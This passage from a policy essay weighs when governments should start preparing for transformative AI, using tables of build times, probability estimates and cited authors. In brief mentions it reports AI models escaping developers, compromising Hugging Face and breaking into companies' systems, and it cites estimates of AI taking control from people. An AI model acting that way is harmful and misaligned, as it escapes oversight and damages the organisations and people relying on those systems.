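The next table applies the invented town's arithmetic to AI, using only illustrative inputs. The three arrival dates cover most of the range of forecasts, and each falls at the end of its year. "Now" means the end of 2026. A one-year measure might be a duty to report incidents to an existing agency, a four-year measure a well-staffed testing agency, and a ten-year measure a treaty with inspections.

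| Serious preparation starts | Build time (years) | Ready at the end of | AI arrives in 2028 | AI arrives in 2035 | AI arrives in 2048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1 | 2027 | 1 to spare | 8 to spare | 21 to spare |
| Now | 4 | 2030 | **2 late** | 5 to spare | 18 to spare |
| Now | 10 | 2036 | **8 late** | **1 late** | 12 to spare |
| In 3 years | 1 | 2030 | **2 late** | 5 to spare | 18 to spare |
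| In 3 years | 4 | 2033 | **5 late** | 2 to spare | 15 to spare |
| In 3 years | 10 | 2039 | **11 late** | **4 late** | 9 to spare |
| In 7 years | 1 | 2034 | **6 late** | 1 to spare | 14 to spare |
| In 7 years | 4 | 2037 | **9 late** | **2 late** | 11 to spare |
| In 7 years | 10 | 2043 | **15 late** | **8 late** | 5 to spare |

In 12 of the 27 cases, the measure is not ready by the time transformative AI arrives. If AI arrives in 2028, only a one-year measure that starts now is ready. If it arrives in 2048, every measure is ready, even a ten-year one that starts in seven years. For a four-year measure, the starting date matters only if AI arrives in 2035.

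The table treats each arrival date as certain, which nobody should. Suppose one forecaster gives even odds that AI will arrive by the end of 2030, and another gives even odds that it will arrive by the end of 2048. To keep the sums simple, each thinks the chance is the same in every year that AI has not yet arrived. A planner who trusts both equally can work out the chance that a measure that takes t years from now will be ready in time:

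½ × 0.5^(t/4) + ½ × 0.5^(t/22)

For a four-year measure that starts now, the first forecaster gives a 50 per cent chance and the second gives 88 per cent, so the planner's chance is the average, 69 per cent.

| Build time | Start now | Start in 3 years | Start in 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 90% | 69% | 51% |
| 4 years | 69% | 55% | 43% |
| 10 years | 45% | 38% | 32% |

The planner's median arrival date for transformative AI is about 2035. Across the planner's whole range of dates, a measure that takes four years to prepare and is started three years from now has only a 55 per cent chance of being ready in time. Someone who planned for 2035 alone would expect it to be ready with two years to spare.

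Delay also hurts the quickest measures most. Waiting three years lowers the chance of having a one-year measure ready in time by 21 percentage points, compared with only 7 for a ten-year measure. Quick measures are also the only ones that can be ready if transformative AI arrives early, which is a reason not to leave them until later.

### Planning for a range of dates

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that nobody should plan around a single date. He gives even odds of transformative AI by 2038, with an 80 per cent range of 3 to 100 years. He thinks a policymaker who understood such a forecast would conclude that experts have no idea when transformative AI will arrive, and he considers that a pretty good summary.

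Ord warns against two mistaken responses to uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive. A minister may pick whichever credible date is most convenient, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year and assumes that it won't. Or the minister may wait until the date is clear, which will probably happen only when AI is about to arrive and few options remain.

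Ord recommends that governments give early arrival more weight than its probability alone would justify, because that is when they would be least prepared. He has nearly the opposite worry about people already working on AI risk, some of whom may be planning only for an early date. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. A project that takes five years, such as writing an influential book, therefore keeps about 80 per cent of the value it would have if the date didn't matter.

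That result depends heavily on the forecast. Under the planner's forecast above, the same project keeps 64 per cent of its value. Ord also wrote before METR's report on Anthropic, which would probably raise the estimated chance that transformative AI arrives early. But even at 64 per cent, a five-year project would often be better than the next best option.

### When the danger grows faster and faster

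The earlier formula for the cost of delay, 2^(delay ÷ doubling time), assumes that the doubling time stays the same. For AI it may not, because better AI can help to build the next generation. Suppose that the danger doubles in the first 12 months, and that each further doubling takes 20 per cent less time than the one before. The number of months that n doublings take is then

12 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ) ÷ 0.2.

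Two doublings take 21.6 months, four take 35.4 and seven take 47.4. The table counts only completed doublings.

| Delay | Steady growth | Accelerating growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 times | 2 times |
| 2 years | 4 times | 4 times |
| 3 years | 8 times | 16 times |
| 4 years | 16 times | 128 times |
| 5 years | 32 times | No finite answer |

The formula breaks down at five years because it fits an unlimited number of doublings into that time, and nothing real grows without limit. A shortage of chips or electricity, or the time that experiments take, would slow the growth before then, and might do so early. If each doubling took 20 per cent longer than the last, the danger would grow only eightfold in four years.

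The two columns are the same for the first two years, so a government that spent those years watching the trend before deciding anything would learn little about which kind of growth it faced. The faster progress METR found at Anthropic is evidence of one speed-up, but not of a series of them.

Institutions may also fall behind because they don't speed up when technology does. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years. At ten times the normal speed, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought a decision made within 24 hours would have been much riskier.

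At that pace, technology would change as much in the four years it takes to build an agency as it ordinarily does in forty, so the agency would open with a design meant for conditions that no longer existed.

### Whether slow adoption gives governments time

Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to take decades to adopt AI, so they think governments have much longer to prepare. If they are right, 2048 is a better guide to the time available than 2028, and every measure in the table would come in time.

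The evidence so far fits both views, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field. People have taken up AI unusually fast, which suggests the barriers are lower than for earlier technologies. But when the review appeared in April, AI had had no visible effect on the economy as a whole. That could mean adoption is slow, or it could be the start of a "productivity J-curve", in which firms spend years reorganising before their output rises.

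Advanced AI might also do the work of its own adoption. A firm that bought computers had to hire people to run them, but Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* points out that AI able to do any office job could do that work too, including training the staff. But the same article treats regulation as a very strong reason to expect a longer gap. However good the software is, a hospital can't let it prescribe drugs until the law allows it.

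Slow adoption gives more time to prepare for some dangers than for others. AI can't cause mass unemployment until most firms use it, so slow adoption would help governments prepare for that. But a system can escape from its developer, or a thief can copy it, before it has any customers. The OpenAI models that compromised Hugging Face this summer were still being tested.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should use the extra time to invest heavily in resilience, meaning defences spread across society, such as better computer security. Otherwise, they argue, policymakers will later be forced into extraordinary measures that cost more and work less well. They distrust attempts to stop dangerous AI from spreading, because these rely on a single chokepoint. People who expect transformative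 AI in two years and people who expect it in decades therefore agree that governments should start preparing now, although they would prepare in different ways.

### What people can leave to later AI

Some work may not be worth doing yet, because AI will soon do it better. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of searching for new drugs by hand when AI may be about to transform drug discovery. Some people extend this argument to nearly everything, reasoning that if superintelligence turns out badly, nothing else will matter, and if it turns out well, it can solve the remaining problems.

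MacAskill and Moorhouse disagree and describe several kinds of preparation that cannot wait. Some dangers may come before any AI that could help with them. For example, a small group might use fairly advanced AI to seize control of a country, and would then also control whatever more powerful AI came later.

Other work depends on people, who will not speed up. Countries take years to negotiate a treaty, and a superintelligent adviser might not shorten that much. Elected leaders serve for years, so those in office when transformative AI arrives may have been elected well before. Officials also need time to learn enough to judge AI's advice. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that American and British civil servants who do sensitive work can't easily use the best models sold to the public.

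Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose two countries each have a 50 per cent chance of reaching superintelligence first, and the winner could take everything. Both would probably prefer a guaranteed half to a coin toss for the whole, but once one has won, it no longer has a reason to share.

This opportunity may already be closing. A country that thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of winning will want 80 per cent of the benefits, and its rival may not accept the remaining 20 per cent. The winner could also break its promise to share them, since by then nobody could enforce it. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that it would be very hard to make such promises credible. Countries should therefore negotiate while they are still unsure who is ahead, and rely on terms they can check along the way more than on promises about what happens afterwards.

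### Waiting for a crisis

Leicht's *Against Wake-Up Calls* explains why relying on a shock to make strong AI policy possible is a poor plan. Many people who want such policy expect a shock to have this effect, which is a reasonable reading of history, since levees, pandemic budgets and the ozone treaty all gained from focusing events.

The shock may never come in a useful form. Good safeguards could prevent the small accidents that would have alarmed people, so that the first harm anyone notices is very large. Job losses could build up so gradually that no single month's losses make the news. Leicht also thinks near-misses hardly count because few reach the headlines, but this seems too strong. Attention surged in September 2026 after a summer in which AI models broke into companies' systems without causing a disaster, although governments have so far done little that is binding.

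People may also fail to connect the harm with AI. A cyberattack that AI made possible looks much like any other, and investigators may take years to trace a new virus. Leicht expects governments to improve computer security or vaccines rather than act on AI itself. Andy Burnham linked November's cyberattack in Britain to AI tools almost at once, but part of the money he announced is for ordinary cyber defences, much as Leicht would predict.

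A shock can also draw attention to the wrong problem. Leicht's example is a convincing fake video that causes a market panic and leads to rules on fake videos. A real example is November's American elections, in which the AI issue that influenced voters was where companies build data centres.

Leicht compares the danger to the Maginot Line, the forts that France built along its border with Germany. Alarmed by German rearmament, France worked harder on the forts, but in 1940 the German army went around them through the Ardennes. The comparison isn't exact, because France had begun the forts before Hitler took power. But Britain did something similar when the pandemic it had prepared for was influenza and the one it faced was a coronavirus.

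Leicht's weakest objection is that governments may get only one chance to respond, because politicians take sides after the first shock and seldom switch. Governments responded separately to SARS, Ebola and COVID-19, and built something new each time. With AI, though, the second shock might follow the first too soon for governments to try again.

### Having the proposal ready

When a shock does open the way, governments usually reach for plans that already exist. gabsherm, in *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, a post by a blogger who writes under that name, describes three American cases:

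- President Bush signed the PATRIOT Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Much of it consisted of surveillance proposals that had been waiting for enough political support.
- Congress approved the bank rescue of 2008 within weeks of the collapse of Lehman Brothers. Treasury officials had drafted the core of it months earlier.
- A commission on cybersecurity published more than 80 recommendations nine months before the public learned of the SolarWinds hack, in which intruders got into many government networks. Congress drew on them for a 2022 law that makes operators of critical infrastructure report attacks.

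Three successes do not show how often preparation works, because nobody keeps a list of the proposals that were drafted but have not been used. All three proposals also came from people inside government or close to it. The political scientist John Kingdon, whose theory gabsherm relies on, argued that the chance to act is brief and goes to those with a refined proposal and someone to take it to. A campaign group with an excellent draft but no contacts in Congress may therefore fail to get it adopted.

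A proposal that is ready when a crisis comes may still be a bad one. The US government used one section of the PATRIOT Act to collect the telephone records of millions of Americans. A federal court ruled in 2015 that the Act did not allow this. Legislators with six weeks to act can't examine a long bill properly, so critics need to examine it before the crisis.

A ready draft also shortens only the debate, so it makes the starting date in the table earlier but does not change the build time. More than three years after Congress passed the law on reporting cyberattacks, the responsible agency had still not finished the detailed rules.

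### Political will and a later arrival

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has tried to estimate how much political will affects the risk that AI takes control from people by comparing several scenarios. He put the risk at about 45 per cent in a scenario roughly like today's, where perhaps ten people in each company are trying to put safety measures in place. For a scenario in which countries enforce a strong international agreement and slow down AI development, he first estimated the risk at about 7 per cent, and later at about 19 per cent.

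These are one researcher's judgements, and no data could confirm them. Greenblatt's later figure for the best case is nearly three times the first, and many experts think the risk is far below 45 per cent to begin with. The comparison between the risk with and without serious government effort is more useful. Greenblatt still thinks such effort would remove more than half of the risk, partly because it would give researchers time to apply methods they already have.

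Governments could also try to delay transformative AI. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree to limit AI development, delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents this as a recommendation, not a forecast. Even if it started now, a measure that takes ten years would finish in 2036, six years too late for superintelligence in 2030 but four years early for 2040.

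But an agreement of this kind also takes time to put in place. If the two governments needed four years to negotiate it and set up inspections, it would take effect at the end of 2030, when superintelligence would already exist. So far they have a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also raise nearly the opposite idea. If developers made some of the easier discoveries sooner, fewer would be left for the period of fastest change, which might then be less abrupt. This would leave somewhat less warning time, and would be a bad trade if safety research were not ready for the earlier start.

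### What it costs to act too early

A rule written early may fit a technology that is soon replaced. The AI bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model. Winter and Bullock report that DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model it was built on. That figure leaves out research and earlier experiments. Even so, the bill would not have applied to a model of the kind it was meant to cover.

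Legislators could have changed the threshold only by passing another bill, which can take a long time. In 2023, the US Congress passed only 27 bills that became law. Winter and Bullock therefore want legislators to let an agency define which models a rule covers and update that definition. They acknowledge that an agency is less accountable to voters, so someone has to watch how it uses this power.

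Too much caution can also lead to deaths. Winter and Bullock argue that excessive regulation of nuclear power kept countries burning fossil fuels, and that the pollution probably killed hundreds of thousands of people. Regulation's share of the blame is disputable, since nuclear plants were also expensive for other reasons. But AI that speeds up medical research would save lives, so a rule that delayed it for no good reason would lead to deaths, even though nobody could identify the victims.

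Governments can also misuse emergency powers. Winter and Bullock left broad emergency powers out of their proposals, partly because of a contract dispute between the US defence department and Anthropic. In their view, the government appeared to be punishing the company with powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime. A late, strong reaction would need these same powers, so a country that refuses to grant them in advance is safer from misuse by its own government but would respond more slowly in a real emergency.

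Money is the smallest sacrifice involved in preparing for transformative AI. A modest increase in spending is easier to justify than the almost unlimited government spending that Winter and Bullock propose. They would fund even measures with a 95 per cent chance of being useless, but the remaining 5 per cent might be a chance of only a very small benefit, so the same reasoning would justify almost any project. A modest increase, such as another $100 million a year for the American AI institute, would cost $1 billion over a decade. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, that would be worth it to living Americans if it cut the risk of a global catastrophe by about two in a million.

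Failed forecasts can do harm beyond wasting money. Ord writes that when experts name a year, they may mean the middle of a wide range, but most people take it as the date after which they can start complaining. The scenario *AI 2027* made this problem worse, because many news reports treated it as a firm prediction. The AI Futures Project now thinks that AI able to replace the best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027. If it puts the chance at 60 per cent, for example, and that number is right, there is still a 40 per cent chance that 2028 will begin with critics saying the forecast was wrong.

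MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that people agree in advance on a sign that rapid change has begun, such as AI doing half of the work of machine learning researchers. Commitments that take effect at that point don't depend on anyone's forecast, and they impose no burden if it never comes. But someone has to measure AI's share of the work, and AI companies have most of the data.

### Measures that help at either date

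A government that can't tell whether AI will arrive in 2028 or 2048 should begin with measures that would be useful in both cases.

| Measure | If AI arrives in 2028 | If AI arrives in 2048 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from developers to a government agency, and protection for whistleblowers | Officials hear about dangers sooner | Officials have two decades of records and experience |
| More technical staff, and a reserve of outside experts | The reserve can start work at once | Staff have learned from several generations of AI |
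| Better protection of model weights | Fewer dangerous systems fall into the wrong hands | Companies have had years to improve their security |
| Draft laws that take effect at an agreed trigger | Legislators have something to pass in a crisis | The drafts are still useful if somebody revises them |
| Defences against cyberattacks and pandemics | They give partial protection | They have paid for themselves, with or without transformative AI |

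Reporting probably takes the least effort of these measures. The Biden administration proposed a reporting rule, which the government later abandoned. According to Winter and Bullock, it would have required about five companies to each send the government one email every few months. Hiring staff is harder because AI companies can pay many times a government salary. A reserve of experts who keep their regular jobs and come in for emergencies would avoid part of that problem.

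Other measures help only if transformative AI arrives early, or only if it arrives late. Founding a new field of research, or training students who will one day run agencies, does little if it arrives by 2028 but could matter a great deal if it arrives in 2048. Detailed rules for today's chatbots could help in the early case but do little in the late one. Ord points out that by 2035 other companies may lead the industry, the technology may be different and the United States will have had at least one new president. Arrangements that depend on particular companies or on friendships with particular officials may not last until then. A government should still try some of the slow projects, because on the planner's forecast a ten-year measure that starts now has a 45 per cent chance of being ready in time.

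The column for 2048 also assumes that whatever a government builds will still work when AI arrives. A testing agency that opens in 2030 would have to keep its budget and its best staff for 18 years, through several changes of government and probably some failed forecasts. The American grants for public health emergencies lost about half their purchasing power over the same length of time.
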